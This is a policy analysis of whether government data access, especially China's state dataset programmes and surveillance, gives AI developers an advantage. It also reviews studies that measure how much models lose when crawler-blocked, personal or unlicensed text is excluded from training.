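In June 2026 the National Data Administration issued a plan for AI training datasets. Hoffman (2026), in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, lists its 19 sectors, which include manufacturing, healthcare, transport, farming, public security and social credit, the system that records whether people and companies have met their legal obligations. The plan adds five newer fields, including robotics and self-driving cars. Each dataset stays with the organisation that made it. A national platform, on trial since April 2026, catalogues the datasets, monitors their construction and lets users search for them. Officials call this arrangement "physically distributed but logically centralized".

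The draft plan set no numerical targets for the end of 2028, promising only "a number of" datasets, applications and companies. CSET's introduction to its translation of the draft, *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), describes the policy as a response to a growing shortage of data in China, above all for AI that acts in the physical world. On this reading, Chinese planners think they are short of data, while Western critics fear they have it in abundance.

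In October 2026 the central government went further and opened a state-owned company, China National Data Group, to supply datasets and text collections for AI. Analysts expect it to tackle barriers to sharing, high costs and an "insufficient supply of high-quality datasets", the state news agency Xinhua reported (闫, 2026, *China establishes data-focused new central SOE to unlock data value*). At a meeting in Xiamen reported in November, officials said AI companies' concern had shifted from whether data exist to whether there are enough of the right data, of good quality (邱, 2026, *国家数据局：加快推进高质量数据集建设*, *People's Daily*).

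### What the official totals contain

China had about 120,000 "high-quality datasets" totaling more than 1,565 petabytes by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). A petabyte is a million gigabytes. By the end of August, China had more than 126,000 datasets and 1,815 petabytes, according to official figures reported by GDN Online (2026).

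| Date | Datasets | Petabytes | Average size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | over 35,000 | over 400 | 11 terabytes | Hoffman |
| September 2025 | not given | over 500 | | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
| June 2026 | about 120,000 | over 1,565 | 13 terabytes | Xinhua |
| August 2026 | over 126,000 | over 1,815 | 14 terabytes | GDN Online |

These volumes are far too large to be text. At four bytes per token, a petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes) would hold 250 trillion tokens. This conversion is roughly right for both English and Chinese, because Chinese characters take up more bytes than English letters but a token covers fewer of them. The 33 trillion tokens that *DeepSeek-V4* reports for its largest pretraining run come to about 0.13 petabytes. If the August total were all text, it would be enough for nearly 14,000 such runs, and would equal more than 350 novels for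 every person alive.

Video fills a petabyte much faster. An hour of high-definition video is about 2 gigabytes, so a hundred cameras recording day and night would fill a petabyte in about seven months. The totals must therefore consist mostly of images, video and sensor records, such as medical scans, satellite pictures, machine readings and road footage. This is consistent with Xinhua's naming scientific research, manufacturing and healthcare among the main fields.

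The totals are therefore a poor guide to whether Chinese language models have more useful training data. A collection of lung scans could support an excellent diagnostic tool, but it would not help a chatbot write better contracts. Enough text for a hundred DeepSeek training runs would take up less than 1% of the total, so the data might include that much, but the published figures do not show how much text there is.

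The official definition of "high-quality" covers data that organisations have already processed, that developers can use directly for training, and that improve a model. Hoffman notes that quality also includes security and a "correct" viewpoint, and the technical standards rule out content that violates socialist core values. Under the same standards, encyclopedia entries and academic papers rank low in sensitivity, while records from a company's internal systems, which an outside developer could not otherwise get, rank as highly sensitive.

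Labelling is a more tangible part of what the state supplies. Seven pilot cities employ about 140,000 people to label data, for example by outlining tumours on scans or marking pedestrians in video. Workers there have labelled 119 petabytes, less than a tenth of the June total.

### Why much of the supply goes unused

Developers can find only a small part of these datasets on the national platform. It had published just over 1,700 by late August, according to 金融界's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12.6万个，总体量超1815PB* (2026), a machine-written item on a Chinese finance site. If that is right, about 1.3% of the official total was on the platform. The platform was only four months old, and other datasets may be available through exchanges or private contracts.

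The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's staff found that datasets on local data exchanges are often duplicates or of low quality. On the government's separate open data platforms, 85% of the data were incomplete in 2023. The National Data Administration's later standards may have improved quality, but its own officials still described quality as the main problem in November 2026.

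Companies that want data mostly buy it directly from each other, much as OpenAI buys from News Corp, rather than through the exchanges. The share of data transactions that companies made through an exchange or registered with one rose from under 5% in 2021 to about 20% in 2024. By value, the four large exchanges together handled only about a twentieth of a market estimated at more than 200 billion yuan a year. These figures do not fit together well, and the staff warn that the exchanges' numbers are patchy and sometimes contradictory, but both put most trade outside the exchanges.

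The companies with the most valuable data for language models have little reason to sell it. Much Chinese writing is in apps such as Tencent's WeChat and ByteDance's Douyin, which rivals' crawlers cannot freely access. Tencent and ByteDance train their own models, so selling that text to DeepSeek would help a competitor. The staff also say that the big technology companies distrust the state-run exchanges, especially since the crackdown on the industry that began in 2020. In 2023, government agencies and state firms accounted for most of the data sold on the Guiyang exchange.

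Some sellers had motives unrelated to AI. Since 2024, Chinese accounting rules have let companies record data as an asset, which makes their balance sheets look stronger, and banks have made some loans against such assets. Local governments' financing companies then used securities backed by data assets to get around borrowing limits. Regulators stopped approving new securities of this kind in June 2026, partly for that reason and partly because underwriting standards were doubtful. People in the industry said the underlying data were unlikely to bring in much money. Targets for the number of datasets, or subsidies for building them, can likewise produce datasets that nobody wants to train on.

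### Whether leading models use state-supplied data

There is no good public evidence that any leading Chinese language model has trained on data supplied by the state. DeepSeek gave the fullest account for V3, the base model for R1. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying it used only "plain web pages and e-books" for pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a wider mixture of data, with no indication that any of it came from the state.

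Kuaishou, a short-video company with its own models, reports a similar mix of training data in the *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026). Its general text comes from filtered versions of Common Crawl and educational web pages, and its code comes from GitHub repositories, programming competitions and synthetic tasks. An American developer could assemble much the same dataset.

Developers could still be using state data without disclosing it. DeepSeek says in its statement on training methods that it licenses some of its data from third parties, but it doesn't name them, and one could be a ministry or a state publisher. Stanford's researchers gave it no points for disclosing its licensed sources, its public datasets or its crawler. But the National Data Administration, whose job is to show that state data help AI, would have every reason to announce that DeepSeek was using them.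 It has published a hundred examples of data put to use, and those that the commission's staff describe concern maps, food safety inspections and drug deliveries.

The state has also released some text made for language models. In December 2023 the Cyber Security Association of China, which works under the CAC, published a vetted collection of Chinese text containing about 50 billion tokens, or about 0.15% of a 33-trillion-token pretraining run. Vetted text may help a developer pass the CAC's assessment, but this amount can't add much to the model's knowledge.

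About half of the 1,815 petabytes dates from after March 2026, so models released in the spring could not have used that half. Later models might, particularly those that work with images, video or machines. For language models, people who worry about Chinese data practices now often point instead to the distillation of American models, which Cory lists as a trend to watch.

### The state's access and the developers' access

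People who argue that China can direct its data often treat the state and Chinese companies as one user. Chinese law gives the state very broad access to the data companies hold. The National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to cooperate with intelligence work, and the Data Security Law requires data exchanges to hand over data when the police or state security agencies ask for it. Cory argues that the state faces no comparable restraint, since no independent court reviews its demands and no rule requires it to disclose them.

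The state's access to data does not give a developer in Hangzhou the right to see it. When the police obtain messages from Tencent, DeepSeek gets them only if an agency decides to pass them on. On paper, the PIPL restricts such sharing. State bodies may use personal information only as far as their statutory duties require, and images from cameras in public places may be used only for public security unless the person separately consents. A company also needs separate consent to pass personal information to another company.

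Those limits may do little to restrain a government that wants to ignore them. Face recognition is the best-documented case of Chinese companies benefiting from data held by the police, and state-funded centres are now producing movement data for robots. But officials have practical reasons not to pool everything. Copying millions of people's medical or tax records to a private company's servers creates a security risk, and security comes first when the CAC and the National Data Administration disagree. Forcing Tencent to share its users' writing with rivals would also weaken one of China's strongest AI companies.

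Europe and China therefore differ less in the data that language model developers can lawfully use than in what their governments could do next. The Chinese leadership could order Tencent to give DeepSeek WeChat posts for training, and users would have little chance of stopping it in court. So far, its policy for text has relied on filters, catalogues and an invitation to trade data.

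## Where government-held data has improved AI

Some kinds of AI depend on data that governments collect or can pay for, though police video and medical scans may do little for a chatbot. China's police have supplied data to face recognition companies, and its local governments fund centres that record robot movements. Health services and armed forces in many countries hold records that no private company could gather. Gains in these fields matter to the argument about frontier models only if they carry over to general-purpose models.

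### Face recognition

Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for other photographs. In training it learns to give similar numbers to pictures of the same person and different numbers to pictures of different people. It therefore needs many pictures of each person, from different angles and in different light, which a network of street cameras produces. Chinese police forces own such networks and hire private companies to analyse the footage. Under one contract, signed in Heilongjiang province in August 2018, a company had to supply a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

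*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines whether such contracts help companies build products for private customers, such as software that tracks shoppers through a store. A company might reuse the police data, or an algorithm trained on it, in its commercial products, but it might also have to move engineers off those products to do the police work.

The economists identified 7,837 Chinese companies that make face recognition software and matched them with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They compared companies that won police contracts with each other, because winning brings money, prestige and political connections as well as data, so comparing winners with losers would reveal little about the effect of the data. They counted a contract as data-rich if, when it was awarded, the police agency's prefecture (a unit of government below the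 province) had more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median, and data-scarce otherwise. The first police contract was data-rich for 387 companies and data-scarce for 532.

Their measure of innovation was the number of software products that each company had registered with China's industry ministry. They sorted the products by intended customer, using a neural network that they had trained on 13,000 hand-labelled examples. Then they estimated an equation that can be written like this:

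products = company effect + period effect + β₂ + β₁ × data-rich + error

The company effect controls for lasting differences between companies, such as a better founding team. The period effect controls for anything that raised every company's output in the same half-year. β₂ is the change after a data-scarce police contract, and β₁ is the extra change if the contract was data-rich. Both have a separate value for each half-year before and after the contract.

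Three years after the contract, companies with data-rich contracts had made an estimated 1.9 more commercial products (margin of error roughly 0.8 to 2.9), an increase of 20.2% over their output before it. They also made 2.9 more products for government customers, an increase of 51.9%, so the police work did not come at the expense of the commercial work. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang suggests that this is because one algorithm can serve both kinds of customer, though he calls this speculation.

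The data seem to have mattered less than the contract itself. By the third year, the gain from a contract in a prefecture with few cameras (β₂) had reached 5.8 commercial products, three times the extra gain from being in a camera-rich prefecture. Some of that 5.8 may come from data, because a police force with few cameras still has some footage. The rest presumably comes from the other benefits of having a government customer, which a democracy can provide without surveillance.

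The two groups' output had followed similar paths before the contracts. The finding changed little after allowing for the size of the contract, the wealth of the prefecture, and the company's age and funding. It also changed little after leaving out Beijing and Shanghai, or companies working for governments in their home province.

The finding is still about how many products companies released, and a company can release more software without getting better at recognising faces. The economists partly address this by showing that companies also released more video-based software, which needs the most data. They had no record of which footage a company received or whether it trained on any, so they inferred access from the number of cameras. The neural network's median accuracy at identifying the intended customer was only 72%.

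The bigger limit for the handicap argument is that every company in the study is Chinese. Beraja and colleagues show that Chinese companies with more police data out-produced those with less, but not whether foreign rivals fell behind. They think government data contributed to China's rise in face recognition and raise the possibility that surveillance states have an advantage in AI, but they leave that question to later research. The contracts they studied also predate the PIPL and its limits on reusing footage from public cameras.

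The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares face recognition software from companies in different countries. Developers submit their software, and NIST tests it mostly on photographs they cannot see, such as mugshots and visa pictures. In the one-to-one test, the software decides whether two pictures show the same person. In the harder one-to-many test, it searches for one person among millions, or more than ten million in the largest trials.

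In April 2022, the Chinese companies SenseTime and CloudWalk held the top two places in this test's one-to-many ranking, ahead of the American company Paravision and the French company IDEMIA, according to Biometric Update's *Top performing developers steady in updated NIST facial recognition 1:N test results*. By October 2024, a start-up from Kazakhstan had the best score in four of the one-to-one categories, as Biometric Update's *QazSmartVision shows out in NIST face biometrics image quality testing* reported, though Chinese companies were still among the leaders.

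The most recent winners are French and American. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most one-to-many scenarios, including a search among 12 million people's mugshots, and had cut its errors on visa photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between companies were narrowing. A month later, Singal (2026) reported in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, had risen sharply in the one-to-many ranking.

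A company can evidently top the rankings without Chinese police footage. The rankings are weaker evidence that Chinese companies have lost their lead, because entry is voluntary and a company that stops submitting disappears from them even if its technology is no worse. The United States has also put several of the Chinese companies, including SenseTime and Megvii, on a trade blacklist. Mugshots are much easier to match than blurred faces in a crowd, where street footage should help most. NIST (2019) already attributed most of the remaining errors in its one-to-many test to ageing, facial injuries and poor pictures.

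Lawful-basis rules do restrict face recognition in Europe. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face search engine from billions of photographs scraped from the web. In 2022 regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million, in part because it had no lawful basis, and ordered it to delete their residents' data. A European company that wanted to train on scraped faces would expect the same treatment. The European company IDEMIA has still reached the top of the ranking. It also has many state customers, supplying biometric systems to about 600 government agencies and other organisations, but it does not disclose whether it trains on their data.

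Very little of this carries over to frontier models. A network trained to match faces learns nothing about contract law or chemistry, and street video contains almost no text. Frontier developers do train on pictures and video, but a large collection of identified faces would mostly improve their chatbots' ability to name strangers from photographs, which developers usually train them to refuse to do.

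### Robots and factories

Chinese governments pay people to produce robot training data because no police force or ministry already has a stock of it. In the centres they fund, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset or a motion-tracking frame guides a robot through the same task, such as folding a shirt, hundreds of times. The robot records its camera footage, its joint movements and often its grip force. A model then learns to predict the next movement from the current view, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. Shanghai opened one of the first centres in January 2025, with room for more than a hundred humanoid robots, and other cities have built their own.

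The amounts of data are still small. AgiBot, a Shanghai robot maker with a similar facility, has released a dataset of about a million recordings from around 100 robots. The recordings total roughly 3,000 hours, less than two years of one person's working time. In 2023, Google DeepMind and a group of university laboratories pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot without a government order.

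The GDPR hardly affects the recording of robots guided by people. The employees who guide the robots know what they are doing and why, so a contract or a notice can deal with most of the legal questions. To make more recordings, a European robot maker needs money for robots, floor space and wages. China's advantage here is that the state pays some of those costs.

Factories could produce far more data than the centres, because the robots there are doing paid work. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, bases its argument on this possibility. In the first loop, which is digital, Chinese developers release their models for anyone to download, other companies adapt them, and the improvements feed into the next models. In the second, which is physical, cheap, open models let factories, warehouses and robot makers install AI. Their machines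 record what happens, and the recordings improve the next version, which more factories then install.

A camera system that checks car doors for scratches can run on a small model rather than a frontier one, if its owner trains the model further on pictures from the production line. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection with high-definition cameras has cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than a million yuan ($140,000) a year.

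American export controls limit China's access to the most advanced AI chips, which are needed mainly to train very large models. A small inspection model can run on much simpler hardware. Luong therefore concludes that the controls slow China in the competition over frontier models but hardly affect the competition over data from the physical economy. Even if the controls on training were fully effective, China might still gain an advantage in manufacturing, logistics and robotics.

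Luong's mechanism is plausible, but the evidence covers only part of it. In the Guangdong example, AI saved a factory money, but there is no evidence that the factory's recordings reached a developer and improved a later model, as the loop requires. A company may well keep its recordings to itself. In Luong's paper, Tang Jie, a co-founder of the developer Z.ai, describes China's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered", and as a leading bottleneck for its models. The largest training set that Luong lists for 2025 is American. NVIDIA trained Cosmos, a model of the physical world, on 9,000 trillion tokens, against 36 trillion for Alibaba's largest language model. Most of NVIDIA's tokens represent video, so the two totals are not really comparable, and Luong calls Cosmos an outlier. Still, NVIDIA was evidently able to assemble an enormous quantity of data about the physical world without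 China's factories.

Luong's argument is about who leads in industry. The advantage Luong describes could grow whether or not Chinese frontier models catch up, and the argument could be right even if no American or European frontier model is worse for lack of data.

In testimony to the same commission in April 2026, Diane Staheli, a computer security specialist at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, argued that interaction with the physical world could become an advantage for the next generation of language models (*Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If a model controls a warehouse robot, each attempt succeeds or fails, which produces a labelled example. Software agents have already improved through this kind of feedback.

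The gain may come slowly because robots can't practice as quickly as software can. A coding agent can attempt a task thousands of times in an afternoon, on thousands of computers at once, and a test program checks each attempt at almost no cost. A robot has to lift each crate in real time, and somebody has to pick up what it drops. So far, language models have mostly helped robotics rather than the reverse. Luong reports that a Shanghai laboratory built a robot control system by adapting one of Alibaba's small language models, which had already learned from text what a cup is. Some leading Chinese scientists, including the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo, think language models will eventually have to learn from the physical world, but nobody has yet shown that factory data makes a frontier model better at law or mathematics.

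Luong and Staheli disagree about how much Chinese privacy rules restrict AI developers. Staheli thinks the rules are much looser than American or European ones, especially for surveillance, shopping, finance and transport, and that this lets companies feed faces, locations and video into their models. Luong lists China's data law among the constraints on Chinese developers, because it limits what apps such as WeChat and Alipay can share. They may both be right about different kinds of data. Video that a city collects for its police can reach the companies working for that city, while WeChat messages mostly stay with Tencent.

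### Health records

Questions about the lawful use of personal data stopped a training project in England, where the National Health Service (NHS) holds records on almost the whole population. In May 2025, researchers at University College London and King's College London announced that they were training a model called Foresight on the records of 57 million people. The records covered about 10 billion events, such as hospital admissions and vaccinations, between late 2018 and the end of 2023. NHS England had removed names and other direct identifiers, and the training took place inside its own secure computer system.

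Researchers built Foresight by training Llama 2, a language model that Meta had released for anyone to download, to predict the next event in a patient's history from the earlier ones. Given a 60-year-old with diabetes and two recent hospital stays, for example, it might estimate the chance of a third. The researchers hoped the health service could use such forecasts to treat people before they became seriously ill.

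Some of the data came from family doctors' records that NHS England had collected during the pandemic for research on COVID-19. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said nobody had consulted it, and doubted that a model meant to predict illness in general counted as COVID-19 research. It asked NHS England to stop and to refer itself to the ICO. NHS England paused the project in June 2025.

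A public health service can usually rely on its public task as its lawful basis, and the law on sensitive data allows for research, so it does not have to pass the legitimate-interests test that a company needs for scraped pages. The doctors instead disputed whether NHS England's legal authority to hold these records covered this use of them. NHS England stopped the project before any court or regulator had found it unlawful. Even so, data protection and medical confidentiality rules kept a democracy's researchers from using data the government already held, which is what Draghi complained of in health research.

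A Chinese hospital group could in principle face similar objections, since the PIPL treats health data as sensitive, but it would be much less likely to face a doctors' committee with the power to make the government stop. The Chinese state could probably get a model like Foresight if it wanted one.

The pause left England without a medical forecasting tool, at least for a time, but had almost no effect on frontier models. Even if each of the 10 billion events took ten tokens to describe, the full set would be 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run. Coded entries for appointments and injections also teach a model little that it cannot learn from medical journals and textbooks. They are valuable for estimating how often one event follows another in a large population, which hospitals need but most chatbot users do not.

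Researchers in democracies can also get such data from volunteers. Delphi-2M, a model that European researchers described in *Nature* in September 2025, forecasts a person's risk of more than 1,000 diseases. The researchers trained it on data from about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running study whose volunteers had agreed to share their health records for research, and then checked its forecasts against the records of 1.9 million people in Denmark. Consent can work for a study that people choose to join, though it is unworkable for billions of scraped pages. However, volunteers are on average healthier and better off than the general population, and training on a whole population's records would have helped Foresight avoid that bias.

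The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will require hospitals and other holders of health data to make it available for approved purposes, mostly from March 2029. These include scientific research and training and testing algorithms, but not advertising or setting insurance premiums. Researchers and companies will apply to a national body for a permit. Patients will be able to opt out without giving a reason, although a country may override the opt-out for some work in the public interest.

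The regulation deals with much of what went wrong with Foresight, although it does not apply in England, which is outside the EU. The law will require the hospital to hand over records, so the hospital will not have to decide whether an old permission covers a new model. The regulation also supplies the exception that the GDPR requires for sensitive data. The applicant must still show an ordinary lawful basis, such as a public task or legitimate interests. National governments will have less freedom to add their own conditions.

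It is much less useful for frontier training. Approved users will work inside a secure system and may take out only data that no longer relate to identifiable people. A developer would therefore have to train its model inside that system, and a secure system for health research is unlikely to have the tens of thousands of processors that a large pretraining run uses. To take the finished model out, the developer would probably have to show that nobody could extract a patient's details from it, the hard test that the EDPB sets for calling a model anonymous. A hospital or small company could adapt an existing open model within these limits, as the Foresight team did.

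### Military data

Armed forces face far fewer of these rules. The GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, chiefly national security, which the EU's treaties leave to each member state. The AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company developed them. The Act applies to any later civilian use of the same system.

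National laws fill part of the gap. In the UK, a defence exemption frees the armed forces from many data protection duties when needed, but they must still have a lawful basis for using the data. An army can easily meet that requirement by pointing to its public task. A contractor has less freedom with data that it collects for itself. If a company scraped Europeans' faces for a commercial product, the GDPR would apply to the scraping even if the company later sold the product to a defence ministry.

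Secrecy is a much bigger obstacle. Only people with security clearance can label classified satellite pictures, and they have to do it on networks cut off from the commercial data centres where developers have most of their computing power. A model trained on secret pictures may reveal some of them, so the army will usually have to treat the model as secret too.

The pictures may also show the wrong things. An army has plenty of footage of its own vehicles on exercise but perhaps only a few dozen clear pictures of an enemy's newest tank, seldom in snow or under netting. A model trained on images from one drone's camera may do badly with another's. Staheli points out that companies in the United States and many allied countries treat their data as valuable property and worry about liability if they share it. Americans may hold more data in total than their rivals but still find it harder to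 combine. Staheli contrasts this with China, where the state can press large companies, research institutes and organisations with defence links to pool their data.

Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews since 2022, which developers could use to train software that picks out targets. Ukraine, a democracy with a data protection law, was able to collect this video because its army was fighting and somebody built a system to save the footage.

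Most transfer between general and military AI models goes from general to military. In 2025, for example, Anthropic released versions of its commercial model Claude adapted for classified work at American national security agencies. Military drone footage might help a model spot vehicles from the air, but secrecy would keep most of that footage out of models the public can use.

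## What models lose when restricted data are left out

Most government-held data would do little for a chatbot, so the handicap argument depends mainly on the web text that rules keep out of pretraining. Researchers can measure what that text contributes by training two models that differ only in whether they see it and giving both the same tests. They have done this for websites that block AI crawlers and, to a much smaller extent, for personal data, but only with models that are small or well behind the frontier.

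### Removing sites that block crawlers

The most careful comparison of models trained with and without restricted data comes from EPFL and ETH Zürich. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) starts from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages selected from Common Crawl. Common Crawl obeys a site's robots.txt file at the time of its visit, but a newspaper that began blocking crawlers in 2024 may still have its 2019 articles in the archive. The researchers therefore checked each site's robots.txt as of January 2025 and removed every page that was closed to any of about a dozen AI crawlers, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance.

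Leaving out the restricted data removed 8% of the tokens. The sites that lost the most pages mainly publish news, science and health information, and include the BBC, the New York Times and WebMD.

Fan and colleagues then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full collection and the other from the filtered one. They call the difference in performance the data compliance gap. On ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5% and the filtered model 42.8%.

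The filtered model's small lead doesn't mean that filtering helps, because it comes entirely from Winogrande, a test with two possible answers to each question. The filtered model scored 57.5% on it and the other 52.2%, where random guessing would score 50%. Without Winogrande, the model trained on everything leads by 41.4% to 41.1%. Both models also scored about 20% on a test with five options per question, which is what guessing would give, and models that are close to guessing will score about the same whatever they trained on.

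The tests on which both models clearly beat chance are more informative. On easy school science questions, the model trained on everything scored 70.0% and the one trained on filtered data scored 69.1%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible next sentence in a description of an everyday scene, both scored 42.0%. The other gaps were about a point or less in either direction.

The researchers then also removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the tokens. The average score was almost unchanged at 42.6%. Scores also held up on questions about politics and about facts that change over time, where newspapers should help most.

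Filtering did more harm in narrower areas. The filtered model did worse on questions that draw on tables and lists, and on claims altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suspect that tables are common on the scientific and medical sites that block crawlers, and that training on newspapers helps a model resist false claims.

They tested medical knowledge with less compute. They took a filtered model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained two versions of it on 100 billion more, one with pages from nine medical sites that block crawlers and one without. The version with those pages scored 63.0% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, compared with 61.4% for the version without them. On a set of claims about science and public health, the scores were 46.9% and 44.5%. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens in total, the medical pages did not improve the PubMedQA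 score. The best estimate for medicine is therefore a loss of about two points, based on one pair of small models.

### Why republished copies soften the loss

When a publisher blocks crawlers, they can still find copies of its articles on other sites. Fan and colleagues searched both collections for passages of 50 tokens that also appear on the New York Times site. They found one in 0.354% of documents in the full collection and 0.267% in the filtered one, so about three quarters of the matches remained after filtering removed the newspaper's own pages. For Medical Xpress, a news site that often reposts material from elsewhere, about nine tenths remained.

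An Italian communications blog, for instance, had reposted a Times article about Google's quantum computing laboratory. A Stanford press release about a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome appeared on Medical Xpress, which blocked crawlers, and on an Australian health education site, which did not.

Facts spread more widely than the wording of the articles that report them. If a government falls, hundreds of sites report it, so a model that was not trained on the Times can still learn who resigned. It is more likely to miss details that only one newspaper reported. On 1,000 questions written from Times articles, the model trained on all the data got 28.9% right and the model trained on filtered data got 27.5%, though a gap that small could be chance with so few questions.

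Copies probably make up for less of the loss when personal data are left out. A patient's post on the German arthritis forum about a reaction to a drug may exist in only one place, since no other site has a reason to repeat it. The model doesn't need to know about that patient, but thousands of such posts might teach it how people describe a side effect in ordinary German, which a medical textbook won't cover as well.

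### Models built only on permitted text

Some developers have gone beyond removing sites that object and have used only text that is in the public domain or licensed for anyone to reuse. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) collects 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including Wikipedia, research papers, US patents, court decisions, open-source code and transcripts of more than 470,000 hours of YouTube video. At four bytes per token, that is about 2 trillion tokens before the researchers filtered out low-quality and duplicate text.

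The Common Pile v0.1 describes two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, trained only on public domain and openly licensed text. One trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Their closest rivals trained on unrestricted data are Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 at the same size, which used about as many tokens. The 1-trillion-token model beat its rivals on more than half of the tests and had a wide lead in writing short programs. The 2-trillion-token model was competitive with Llama 2, although the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach that total. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests.

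Kandpal and colleagues also trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection. FineWeb, a web crawl filtered without regard to licences, produced the best model on most tests. The Common Pile produced the best one on academic and school science questions but did significantly worse on tests of everyday common sense, including HellaSwag. The researchers cite earlier work showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sport, and the Common Pile contains little of this material.

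This matters for data protection because personal blogs contain a lot of personal data. A privacy rule strict enough to exclude pages about identifiable private people would keep a chemistry paper but remove a blog about someone's allotment. Filtering by robots.txt instead raised the share of personal blogs in the collection that Fan and colleagues filtered, presumably because newspapers block crawlers more often than bloggers do. The Swiss result therefore can't show that a strict privacy rule would do little harm to models, and the Common Pile result suggests that they would lose some everyday knowledge.

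*Common Corpus* (2025) describes a collection of similar size, about 2 trillion tokens, built with support from the French culture ministry. The collection covers more languages and contains much less English. In the controlled comparison, the model trained on it scored lower than the Common Pile's on every test, but the tests were all in English. The collection also has little text in smaller languages, with only about 8 billion tokens of Dutch, for example, mostly from texts about 140 years old.

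The largest model in this group is Swiss. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. They did not ask for permission to use the data, but like Fan and colleagues, whose study came from the same project, they applied the robots.txt files of January 2025 to older crawls. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. They also replaced some personal details with markers and discarded the most toxic 5% of documents in each of nine languages.

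Meta's Llama models of the same sizes are a fair comparison, since Meta also trained them on about 15 trillion tokens. The Apertus team tested both families and reported these average scores, in percent:

| Tests | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Apertus 70B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | 65.8 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Factual knowledge | 56.9 | 53.2 | 58.9 | 66.7 |
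| Coding and mathematics, after post-training | 44.2 | 60.0 | 54.4 | 74.3 |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama is version 3.1 in the first two rows and version 3.3 in the third.

At 8 billion parameters, Apertus scores at least as well as Llama on knowledge tests, helped by questions about many countries' cultures, which suit its wide range of languages. At 70 billion, it scores almost eight points lower. One possible reason is that a large model can learn rarer facts, so it loses more when some sites are missing. Fan and colleagues warn about this, since larger models memorise more and do so faster. The other possibility is that the larger training run went less well. The team had a tight schedule and could not work out the best learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change after each batch. The published scores fit both explanations.

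Missing web pages probably explain little of Llama's lead over Apertus in coding and mathematics. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most rivals had received extra reinforcement learning, which improves these skills, and Apertus had not. Apertus trained on openly licensed code, and the Comma models did well in coding after training on the same kind of material.

### A model that asked first

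GPT-NL, a Dutch model financed with €13.5 million of public money, comes closest to being a model built on consent. Its developers, led by the research institute TNO, start from the position that they need copyright holders' permission. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes the public part of the training set, which has 36 billion tokens of newly collected Dutch, 207 billion of English, 232 billion of code, and 48 billion of German and Danish. The developers also licensed private material, including the archives of most major Dutch news outlets.

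The developers left out most of the web. They also left out Wikipedia, because its licence requires people who adapt the text to share the result on the same terms, and they thought this requirement might apply to a model trained on it. They replaced Wikipedia with Dutch sentences generated from Wikidata, a free database of facts, after deleting entries about people who have no Wikipedia page.

Privacy First, a Dutch campaign group, called GPT-NL the first language model in the world that demonstrably complies with the GDPR, according to CIO Platform Nederland's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026). Complying seems to have weakened the model's performance. The policy analyst Paul Keller compared its scores on four Dutch tests with those of the smaller Apertus model in Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026). Apertus scored higher on all four, although GPT-NL's developers designed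 it for Dutch and gave it 26 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Apertus has. GPT-NL scored barely above random guessing on factual knowledge, while Apertus scored 41 on a scale where guessing earns about zero.

Keller blames GPT-NL's scores on the policy of using only authorised text but concedes that this is not a controlled experiment. Apertus trained on more than 25 times as many tokens as GPT-NL. The GPT-NL scores also date from before its post-training, and its developers want it to summarise and explain documents it is given rather than remember facts. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports that Frank Brinkkemper, GPT-NL's research and development manager, calls the early results encouraging because the model summarises better than older ones such as GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

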